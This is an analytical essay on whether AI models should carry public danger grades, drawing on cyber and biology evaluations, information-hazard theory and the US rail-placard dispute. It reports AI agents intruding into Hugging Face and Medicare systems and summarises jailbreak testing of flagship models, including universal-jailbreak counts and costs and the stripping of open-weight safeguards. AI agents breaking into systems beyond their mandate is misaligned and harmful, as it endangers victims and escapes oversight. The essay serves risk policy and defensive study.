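Developers can deliberately grade a model too high. To put a model below a threshold, a developer has to show that it lacks some ability. This is hard because a model may fail a badly run test of something it can do. A cautious developer therefore assigns the higher grade whenever it cannot rule the ability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The same label can then mean either that a model has the ability or that nobody could rule it out.

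Whether a responder should act on the weaker kind of grade depends on what acting costs. A precaution is worth taking if

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose an intrusion would cost the hospital $2 million, and a model with the top-grade ability would raise the chance of one by 10 percentage points unless the administrator acts. If a precautionary "cannot rule out" grade means a one-in-five chance that the ability is real, the expected increase is 2 points, which adds $40,000 to the expected loss. She should then pay $20,000 to close the gap, but not $100,000. With a confirmed grade, the added expected loss is $200,000, and both precautions make sense. The figures are invented, but precautionary grades seem useful mainly to people with cheap precautions. A label should therefore state whether its grade is confirmed or precautionary.

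#### The novice laboratory trial

Much of the evidence behind biology grades also comes from written tests, and an AI model may answer questions about laboratory work very well without being much help to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

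Only 4 people (5.2%) in the group with language models finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers, so those classifiers can't explain the poor result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models did help with some of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with access to them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further in most tasks. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were completed by a larger share of the people with access. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely.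 The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The trial doesn't justify a public-health office ignoring a "High" biology grade. It was too small for the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with model access to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for roughly the last two weeks. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to the model.

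A model's good answers are also more useful to someone who can judge them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, a difficulty a trained biologist would not have. The trial is therefore a good reason to distrust any grade based only on question sets, but it provides little evidence of what a skilled person could do with a 2026 model.

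#### Grades that are too low, too old or on the wrong copy

Testers can also miss a capability. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before, and it suspects they can do more than it observed. Responders should remember that a low grade covers only what somebody thought to test.

The same test also overstates the danger because the simulated network had no human defenders and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so a hospital with old equipment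 and a small security staff shouldn't take much comfort from these caveats.

A grade can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because people find better ways to use it and build tools around it. A scale can also run out of levels. OpenAI gave Astra its top cyber grade in September. By December AISI had shown that the model could break into a hardened network without help. OpenAI had no higher grade to give it, so an administrator who watched only the grade would have seen no change.

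Removing an open-weight model's refusals doesn't change its capabilities, so its hazard grade still roughly applies to the altered copy. But if somebody trains the copy further on specialised material and gives it abilities the original lacked, no one would have tested that version, and the old grade would be too low.

Responders can tolerate a fair amount of error in the cyber grades, because faster patching also helps against human attackers. The biology grades are harder to justify, since the one large trial found that models gave beginners little help, and the precautions can be expensive.

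### How much warning time a grade gives

The best argument for labelling is that a developer's grade for a closed model is also a rough forecast of what models anyone can download will be able to do some months later.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such forecasts are possible. They treat a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on computation for training:

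performance in year *t* = *fₜ*(investment)

Chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, so *f* rises every year at every level of spending. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The developer with the largest budget is therefore the first to reach the performance a given capability needs. Developers with less money reach it later, once *f* has risen far enough.

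If the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every *h* months, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget reaches that level *h* × log₂(*k*) months after the leader. In image recognition, better methods alone halved the required computation about every nine months. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the leader's budget would be about 27 months behind.

Actual delays are much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Either costs fall faster for language models than they did for image classifiers, or the leaders' budgets are less than eight times the followers', or the followers learn from the leaders in some other way.

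AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between leading open-weight and closed models in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February, and on long simulated attacks it matched one from November 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

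Later figures suggest a slightly longer delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though it notes that private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap because of faults at the companies hosting the open models. If the four-month figure were understated by that much, the true delay would be nearly eight months.

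OpenAI announced Astra's Critical grade on 1 September 2026. Assuming a lag of four to seven months, the administrator can estimate that open-weight models with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. Barry's figures narrow this to March or April.

She shouldn't rely too heavily on those dates. AISI measured its lag against models released up to February 2026 and warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. They seem to have been slow to do so. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the strongest open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails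 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A few months is enough time for some precautions but not for others. The administrator can speed up her patching, restrict access from the internet and practise restoring her backups by spring. She probably can't replace a hospital's old scanners and laboratory machines by then, because that takes budgets and contracts. A public-health office that wants to enlarge its laboratories or stockpiles may need years.

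AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models. If that pattern holds, people who could not have afforded the closed model will be able to afford the open model that succeeds it.

The forecast works only when a closed model comes first. If an open-weight model sets a new record itself, its label would arrive at the same time as the danger, unless someone tests the model before release. This nearly happened with Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot AI had announced that it would release the weights at the end of the month. Anyone who learned about the model from that assessment had about a week before the planned release. The delay also doesn't protect anyone from misusers who gain access to a closed model. Elderson told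 European banks in May that malicious actors "might have access to this technology soon".

### What responders do with a warning

Network defenders can do a lot. After the Zero Energy results, Haigh urged organisations to take systems off the public internet if they don't need to be there, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and disconnect old equipment that they can't monitor or repair. He also told them to make sure they could isolate a compromised system without shutting down critical services such as hospital wards.

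Elderson acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it had become more urgent. This slightly weakens the case for labels, since a well-run hospital would already be doing these things. But most organisations aren't that well run, and the speed of the work matters a lot. Elderson said that attackers may now need perhaps 30 minutes, rather than weeks, to work out a flaw from the patch that repairs it. A bank that installs patches monthly would be exposed for nearly the whole month.

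Ambulance and poison-centre staff can do very little with a grade, because they treat patients the same way whichever model was involved. To decide what to stock or train for, they would need to know which substances to expect. No developer's grade includes that information, and none should, because it would also help misusers.

Public-health planners could use a biology grade as one reason among several to spend more on detection. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 workshop where 22 specialists drew up defences covering supply chains, critical infrastructure and the models themselves. Stronger supply chains would also help against a natural epidemic.

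#### Emergency plans

Responders act faster on a warning when they have already agreed what to do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could detect an AI threat, alert the right people, and respond in time. It found gaps at every step.

One of their scenarios resembles the labelling problem. A company tests a model, finds dangerous biological capabilities, adds safeguards and releases the weights. Some of its scientists doubt that the safeguards will hold, and within a few months people find a cheap way around them. Company staff know about the danger first, and the government might not hear about it until late. Wasil and colleagues thought that even if a junior official heard, he might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why it mattered.

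A public grade would help with both of those problems. Nobody has to pass it up the chain, and a senior official can see that the developer itself considers the model dangerous. But a grade doesn't prepare anyone to respond. For that, Wasil and colleagues wanted written plans with defined triggers, telephone numbers and regular drills. A danger grade could be one of the triggers.

Some of this has changed since 2024. Wasil and colleagues relied on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report safety-test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But government testers have become more open, as the published assessments of Kimi K3 and Astra show. Warnings also reach senior officials more easily. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve received a warning about Mythos Preview in time to call in the banks in the month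 of the announcement.

The response still looks improvised. The ECB hastily arranged its meeting, and Pape found no formal expectations from American bank regulators nearly two months after Anthropic's announcement. Financial regulators also have staff for this and a short list of institutions to call, while a hospital administrator is less likely to get a call from anyone.

#### Too many warnings

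A common objection is that people stop listening if warnings come too often. Weather research gives this some support. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates.

Danger grades could suffer from this even when they are correct. A family that shelters from a tornado can see an hour later whether it came, but an administrator who works through a weekend because of a Critical grade and then sees no attack can't tell whether the grade was wrong, her patches worked, or nobody tried. It may feel like a false alarm to her either way. Grades assigned as a precaution would also add actual false alarms.

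The months after April 2026 suggest that the advice people learn to ignore is mostly general and repeated. Elderson said that the ECB had been raising the same cybersecurity issues with banks for years. He described the earlier pace as "andante" and demanded "presto" only in response to Mythos Preview. The banks had heard all the advice before but had lacked a specific new reason to follow it quickly. One episode can't show that the effect would last, and in December the NCSC was again repeating its calls for better defences.

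If every leading model is graded Critical, defenders will probably stop reacting to the grade because they learn nothing new from it. Developers and governments could limit this by publicizing only the first model to cross each threshold and listing later ones in a register for those who need the names. Each announcement should also include an action readers can take, as Haigh's did.

### Public labels and private messages

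OSFI sent its warning, which named the model, by private email to the people who run the defences of Canada's banks and insurers. The public heard about it only in July, after Reuters made an access-to-information request, and parts of the email are still secret. In a sector where a regulator has a list of contacts, a private message can evidently serve the same purpose as a label, and it can include advice that an attacker shouldn't see.

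But private channels leave people out. Anthropic refused European banks access to Mythos Preview, and the ECB could only hope that American banks would share what they had learned. The company gave high-level briefings to the European Commission and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries and central banks. Hospitals, small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software don't usually get such briefings, and no one has a complete list of these organizations and volunteers. They had to rely on public information. A public warning seems hard to replace for such a large and scattered group.

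Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are harder for supporters of labels to use as evidence. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A label on the model behind them could have made Hugging Face's staff more watchful beforehand. During the attack, the staff needed to know whose agents these were and whom to ask to stop them. OpenAI could not have told them because it had not yet noticed that its agents were involved. Better monitoring at OpenAI and a phone call to Hugging Face would have helped far more.

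In Australia, OpenAI learned in August that the online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, had been accessed, but it did not tell the government until 10 September, at least ten days later. The government needed to know which system was affected and when. A prompt direct notice would have included those details, which even an accurate danger grade leaves out.

A public warning is useful in the months before an intrusion, when nobody knows who the victims will be. Once an intrusion has begun, the victim needs a direct notice. The administrator could plan her spring work without the model's name, from a public warning that a model can now break into hardened networks unaided and that models with the same ability will probably be free to download in about half a year. Hosting sites do need the name, but there are few enough of them to tell privately.

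## The argument that labels help people who want to cause harm

The public warning that lets a hospital's network administrator plan her spring work also reaches people who want to break into the hospital. It can help them even if it is entirely true and mostly published already, which makes it an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined the term to cover true information that has spread or might spread.

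### How true information does harm

Bostrom distinguishes several forms that such information can take. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. No danger label should contain anything like that. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, because people who learn that something is possible may try to build it. A top danger grade poses a slight idea hazard, since rival developers and governments learn from it that someone has built such a model, but they would usually learn this from the launch anyway.

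The attention hazard matters most for labels. Drawing attention to a particularly potent idea can raise the risk even if the idea is already public. An adversary has to work out which of many ways to do harm is most likely to succeed, and anyone who publicly points out a few strong candidates does part of that work for him. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more an enemy can learn from them. Labels have the same problem, because more accurate grades make them more useful to both responders and misusers.

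Silence can also backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, if a public register graded 300 biological tools and left five entries blank, an adversary might conclude that those five were valuable.

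Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how scientists in 2013 reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. A secret danger grade could stay wrong for just as long, because few people could check it.

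Bostrom catalogued ways that information can do harm. He deliberately did not estimate how common or serious those harms are, or whether the benefits of openness outweigh them.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The standard example of an attention hazard comes from Afghanistan. After the American-led invasion in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included a 15 April 1999 message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, another al-Qaeda leader. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reprints part of the message.

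Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy did this by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

The message seems to be genuine. According to the Taipei Times (2002), a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used a computer that the *Journal* bought. It is less certain that al-Zawahiri was right about how his group's interest began. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the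 same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Lewis and colleagues write that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the memo only shows what one leader believed about his own group. Osama bin Laden had also declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so al-Qaeda had a motive to look for them anyway. Still, terrorists rarely write down that their enemies' warnings gave them an idea, and this leader had no obvious reason to lie to Atif about it.

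Al-Zawahiri remembered warnings that these weapons were easy to make, but al-Qaeda found them hard to make. Its programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The scientist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment but got no further than a harmless vaccine strain.

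Lewis and colleagues mention an older case that ended worse. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they considered the weapons useful, so it developed its own and used them in the Second World War. As a state, Japan had resources that al-Qaeda lacked. Attention hazards are probably most serious when they reach someone who is competent but has not yet considered this way of doing harm.

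In both cases, the information that attracted interest was about a whole class of weapons. Cohen's warning gave no recipe and named no supplier. Leaving a model's name out of a public warning therefore removes only part of the attention hazard, because a misuser still learns that AI models can now help with a certain kind of attack.

### From a label to an attack

A label on an AI model helps a misuser cause harm only if he does not already know how capable the model is and the label makes the model easier to find or more attractive to him. He must also be able to get the model, get past its safeguards and carry out the rest of his plan. The table shows roughly how far each premise holds for a closed frontier model with restricted access (case A), a capable open-weight general model (case B) and a little-known biological tool that anyone can download (case C).

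| Premise | Case A: closed frontier model | Case B: open-weight general model | Case C: little-known biological tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| He does not already know how capable it is | Mostly false | Mostly false | Mostly true |
| The label saves him effort or raises his interest | A little | Somewhat | A lot |
| He can obtain it | Only by passing the access checks or stealing it | Yes | Yes |
| Its safeguards do not stop him | Varies by developer | True, because he can alter it | Mostly true |
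| He can carry out the rest of the plan | More likely for a cyber attack than a biological one | More likely for a cyber attack than a biological one | Doubtful without training |

The argument is weakest for case A because a misuser probably already knows about the model and can't easily get it. It is strongest for case C, but even there its last step is doubtful because biological tools are hard to use.

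A public label can inform many would-be misusers and still help few of them, because people with the skill to complete an attack are also the most likely to know the tools already. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people would like to misuse a certain biological tool. Ten have the training to do so, and eight of those already know about it. None of the other 90 has heard of it. A label would be news to 92 people, but only two of them could use the tool. If skill and knowledge were unrelated, about nine of them could.

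Even two cases would matter, because with a biological weapon one may be enough. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece of information matters less when more of the other pieces are missing. The name of a tool is one piece, and it matters most to someone who has nearly all the others, such as a trained biologist from a neighbouring field who has never had a reason to look at these tools.

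### What misusers already know

The usual reply is that misusers don't need labels, because companies advertise what their models can do, benchmark tables rank them, and newspapers report the results. This is largely right for famous general models. Anyone who followed the news in April 2026 knew that Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws. Public rankings of programming ability are also a reasonable guide to how well a model could attack software.

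The reply assumes that misusers follow such things. Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of publicity depends on how many misusers there are and how skilled they are. If there are only a few and they are highly skilled, publicizing easy-to-find information does little harm, because they probably have it already or soon will. If there are many unskilled ones, it can be risky, because many of them would never have found the information on their own. An unskilled person could also understand the label "Critical" without knowing how to interpret a benchmark table.

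Nobody seems to know which of these descriptions fits the people who might misuse AI for biology. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticizes policymakers for treating bioterrorism as an imminent threat without much analysis of who the terrorists might be, what they want and what skills they have.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, lists known cases of lone actors who planned shootings and bombings with the help of AI models, a terrorist group that used them in combat and in its daily operations, and states that used them in cyber attacks. Its sources include Anthropic's 2025 account of a cyber-espionage campaign, a study of Boko Haram, and a news report about a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters. If this allegation is true, the attackers used one of the best-known AI products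 in the world, which people can find without a danger label.

Timm and colleagues don't explain how any of these people chose a model, so the cases only weakly support the reply. The cases are also a biased sample, because a developer can notice misuse of its own service, as Anthropic did, but has no record of what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. People who looked for an obscure tool and found one would be the least likely to appear on such a list.

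The reply mostly fails for obscure biological tools. The Global Risk Index found more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019 (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). Suppose ten of the 1,100 would suit a misuser's purpose. If he tried the tools in random order, one a day, he would take about 100 days on average to find a suitable one. With a public list of the ten, he would need one day. A real misuser would rule out most tools by reading their descriptions, so the list would save him less than 99 days, but it would still help him a great deal.

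### Agents that can find the tools

That calculation assumes that he searches alone. Lee and colleagues at RAND tested whether AI agents could do the searching. They gave seven leading language models web access and asked them to choose biological tools for various tasks. Some questions concerned a single function, such as designing a protein, while others described a realistic design project. The models answered both kinds in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

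All seven models could identify tools for particular functions, and many scored at or near 80% on those questions in both formats. They all did worse on the realistic scenarios. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because models that answered nearly every question also scored noticeably lower.

If an agent's suggestion is right four times out of five, and each new suggestion is as good as the last, a misuser has to try 1.25 tools on average. At one tool a day, a public list would save him about six hours instead of three months. Withholding a label protects much less against someone with such an agent, and it will protect even less as agents improve.

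Labels could still help a misuser, however. The agents were good at naming a tool for a given function, but a misuser first has to know which function would serve his purpose. The agents' lower scores on realistic scenarios suggest that they are less reliable at making that connection. He would learn from a danger grade that experts consider a particular tool worrying, which is closer to what he wants to know. The closed models in the test also frequently refused questions that involved some risk, or their filters blocked the answers, so a misuser who wanted dependable help would probably have to use an open-weight model.

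Finding a tool is also easier than using it. Lee and colleagues had the agents perform simple tasks with two biological tools. The agents could operate both, but most could not complete the tasks every time. They often failed because they made mistakes when working on their own or mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues conclude that even people with deep knowledge of biology may find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told.

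Better agents would let more untrained people use biological tools, so more misusers could act on a label. But misusers would also need the label less, because an agent that can run a tool can almost certainly find one. The second effect seems likely to be larger for people who depend entirely on the agent, since choosing a tool was already the easier part in RAND's tests.

Agents may also make restrictions on tools less effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents could help users find alternatives to a restricted tool, or reproduce some of its functions from published papers and open-source software. Keeping quiet about one hazardous tool is less useful if an agent can suggest a substitute.

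### Getting hold of the model

A label on a closed model might make stealing its weights more tempting. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and access checks, and the developer could not shut it off. The label doesn't make it easier to pose as an approved customer.

Rivals copy a country's military inventions by observing them or by spying, and Bostrom thinks the secrets may leak faster the further ahead the country is. A danger grade might attract thieves for a similar reason, because a top grade that no other company's model has received publicly shows that its developer is ahead.

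The groups most capable of stealing weights from a leading AI company are probably intelligence services and well-funded criminals. They would be watching such a company anyway and would learn little from the grade, but it could still influence how much they spend. An intelligence officer who wants money for a difficult operation can make a better case if the developer itself has placed the model in the highest danger category. There seems to be no public evidence that this has happened, but the risk is a good reason for a developer to secure the weights before announcing the grade.

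A stolen model would also disrupt the responders' plans. The hospital's administrator expects open-weight models with similar abilities some months after the announcement. If thieves already have the original, she has less time to prepare than she thinks, and she may never learn of the theft.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its safeguards are not much of an obstacle to misuse. Timm and colleagues bypassed one such model's safeguards and had it write most of the hundreds of harmful requests they needed for their tests. A misuser who lacks their expertise can download a copy that someone else has altered. Labeling such a copy as having no safeguards would advertise it to people who want to cause harm.

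### Publishing which safeguards are weak

A misuser learns from a capability grade how much a model could help him if it answered his requests, and from a safeguard grade how likely it is to answer them. FAR.AI publishes safeguard grades. It tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four leading companies in July 2026. They used 1,500 combinations of common jailbreak techniques, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyber attacks. A combination first had to work on half of eight requests in a field, and then on half of another 24. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests for that field and counted those that succeeded on at least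 75% as "universal" jailbreaks.

None of the combinations tested was a universal jailbreak for two of the four models. For the other two, 18 and 63 of the random combinations were universal, as were 231 and 385 of the expert's 500. Finding one by random search cost less than $300 for each of these weaker models. For the two stronger models, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that it would cost at least $14,000, if it is possible at all. These prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

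The counts may be too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample. But nobody tested whether the harmful answers were accurate or would actually help an attacker, so the model with the weakest safeguards could also give the least useful advice.

Timm and colleagues worry that terrorists who meet resistance from one model could "shop around" for another. But their public leaderboard names the models and ranks them from least to most secure, which is information those terrorists would want. The public report does leave out operational details of the successful jailbreaks. The companies received the complete version before publication, and governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request it.

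They defend publication by arguing that transparency will make companies compete on security. The weaker companies could meet FAR.AI's minimum standard with defences that others have already published and deployed. The argument is stronger for safeguard grades than for capability grades, because a company that ranks last can improve its filters but can hardly remove a dangerous capability from a model that defenders also want to use.

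The argument depends on how quickly companies make the repairs. The final round of tests began in the week of 13 July, and FAR.AI launched the leaderboard on 29 July, so the companies had at most about two weeks to respond to the final results. Timm and colleagues say that the strongest safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of work. New versions don't always help. One company's newer model no longer had the universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in its predecessor, but it had as many or more in each of the other four fields. A misuser who read the ranking on the first day could reasonably expect it to stay useful for a while.

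The ranking would save someone who wants to cause harm much less time than a ranking of 1,100 biological tools would, because only four companies' flagship models are on the list and he could try them all in an afternoon. But each attempt on a closed model leaves a record with its developer, and a series of suspicious requests may get him noticed. The ranking would let him skip the models most likely to refuse him, which would remove some of the best chances to catch him before he does any harm.

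A label that combined the two grades would be worse than either alone. FAR.AI's ranking covers only safeguards, but people can easily find capability scores for the same models and combine them. A ranking of safeguards would be safer if FAR.AI first gave the companies several months to fix the weaknesses it found. The threat of a bad public result would still put pressure on them, and some of the weaknesses would be gone by the time a misuser saw the ranking.

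## The dispute over warning placards on American rail cars

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal officials considered removing the warning placards from some railway tank cars because terrorists might use the placards to choose a target. They eventually kept them. The case is a close precedent for AI danger labels because the same placard could inform both a fire crew and an attacker, and the officials had very little evidence about the attackers.

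### What a fire crew learns from a placard

A placard is a diamond-shaped sign on each side and end of a truck, rail car or container that carries hazardous goods. Its colour and symbol show the type of danger, and a digit at the bottom gives one of nine hazard classes, such as 2 for gases or 8 for corrosive materials. Bulk shipments also display a four-digit number for the substance, on the placard or on a separate sign, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Role of Hazardous Material Placards In Transportation Safety and Security* (2003). The chlorine placard has a skull and crossbones and the number 1017.

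Firefighters who reach a derailment can stop at a distance and read the numbers on the placards through binoculars. They then look up each number in the Emergency Response Guidebook, which the American, Canadian and Mexican governments publish together. The guidebook describes the dangers of the substance, how firefighters can protect themselves and the public, and what to do about a fire or a leak.

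Fire services learned the value of placards from accidents. In February 1978, propane from a derailed train exploded in Waverly, Tennessee, and killed 16 people. Ken Leiser and Andrew Schneider of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported in 2003 that firefighters there had not known what was in the burning cars.

Missing placards would also cause trouble when the cargo is harmless. The U.S. Department of Transportation expected that crews without placards would treat every incident as the most dangerous kind until they could rule that out. They would work more slowly, close more highways and evacuate more schools and hospitals. The longer closures would endanger responders, because secondary crashes at highway incidents are a major cause of responder deaths and injuries.

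### The proposal to remove the placards

The idea of hiding what rail cars carried came from the security side of the government. According to Leiser and Schneider, a White House strategy of February 2003 called the marking of hazardous rail cars an "area of concern" and suggested markings that terrorists could not easily decipher. The Transportation Department had just finished its own review and wanted to keep the placards, but the Department of Homeland Security kept pushing to remove them.

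On 16 August 2004 the two departments asked for public comments in a joint notice, *Hazardous Materials* (Research and Special Programs Administration and Transportation Security Administration, 2004). They were considering whether to remove placards, names and all other identifying marks from tank cars that carry materials poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine. They also asked whether to ban distinctive paint and company names, because people can often tell what a car contains from who owns it.

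The proposal covered about 10 million of the 3.1 billion tons of hazardous materials that Americans ship each year by all routes. But under it, a crew that found any tank car without a placard could no longer have assumed that it held something like vegetable oil, because cars carrying the most poisonous cargoes would have had no placard either.

The notice also raised the compromise of keeping the placards and removing only the more specific marks. A crew would then know that a car held a poisonous gas but not which one. This resembles an AI warning that describes the danger without naming the model.

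Firefighters, rail workers and large chemical companies opposed removing the placards, while the railroads had doubts about them. Christopher Drew reported in the New York Times in March 2005 that the Association of American Railroads had supported placards until 11 September, "when it became clear they presented a security risk". Jamie Conrad, a lawyer for the chemical industry's main lobby group, conceded that a placard might "advertise a little bit" which cars were best to attack. But he said that removing the placards would certainly lead to deaths in accidents, while the threat of a terrorist waiting beside the track was only theoretical.

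Firehouse's *Security Vs. Safety* reports that the International Association of Fire Chiefs would accept a replacement for placards once somebody had shown that it worked, paid for it in full and trained firefighters and police to use it.

### The case for keeping them

The main evidence in favour of placards was the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2003 report, which drew on two workshops with fire chiefs, carriers, chemical firms and security officials. The department considered two kinds of attacker. A well-organised group may plan for up to two years, long enough to find out where dangerous cargo is without reading placards. An opportunist who sees a placard learns little about whether the car is worth attacking, because he can't tell how much is inside and carriers leave placards on cars that contain only residue.

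The argument about planners seems stronger than the one about opportunists. The department also wrote that a placard shows a type of hazard and not necessarily a particular substance, so a terrorist couldn't tell the worst cargoes from milder ones. That is true of many packages on trucks, but the four-digit number on a bulk tank car identifies the substance. Under the rules of the time, a chlorine car also had to carry the cargo's name and the words "INHALATION HAZARD". An opportunist would therefore have known what the cargo was, though not whether the car was full.

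Outsiders could not fully check the argument about the planners either. It depended on how easily terrorists could identify cars by other means, and the department removed that part of the report before publication as sensitive security information, though the table of contents still lists the methods by name. The department's best evidence for keeping the placards was itself an information hazard, because publishing it would have helped the people the department was worried about.

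#### Why the substitutes fell short

The department considered several replacements for placards and rejected each as a general solution. Escort vehicles could deter thieves and inform fire crews, but they would be affordable only for a few extremely dangerous shipments, and their presence would hint that the cargo was valuable. A central database could give crews more detail than any placard, but it did not exist yet, would be enormously expensive and would become an attractive target.

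Electronic tags looked more promising because every American freight car already had two, but these held little more than the car's identification number. Tags that listed the cargo would have required readers for a vast number of people, including volunteer firefighters, whose departments had small budgets and high turnover. Terrorists could also buy readers. A firefighter might also have to get closer to a leaking car to read a tag than to read a placard.

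The substitutes failed largely because so many people need the information. More than a million responders might have to deal with hazardous cargo, and nobody could give that many people special equipment without some of it reaching attackers.

#### The accident record

Drew reported that chemicals leaked from dozens of rail cars a year. Health departments in 16 states recorded 1,165 rail releases of hazardous substances from 1999 to 2004, according to the CDC's *Public Health Consequences from Hazardous Substances Acutely Released During Rail Transit*. Their count, almost 200 a year, also included very small spills. Only 46 of the 1,165 releases hurt anyone. Those 46 injured 271 people, four of whom died, three of them in a single accident in Texas in June 2004.

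These figures show that crews often had to deal with leaking cars and that a few accidents caused most of the harm. Because crews had placards throughout the period, we can't tell from the figures how many people the placards protected.

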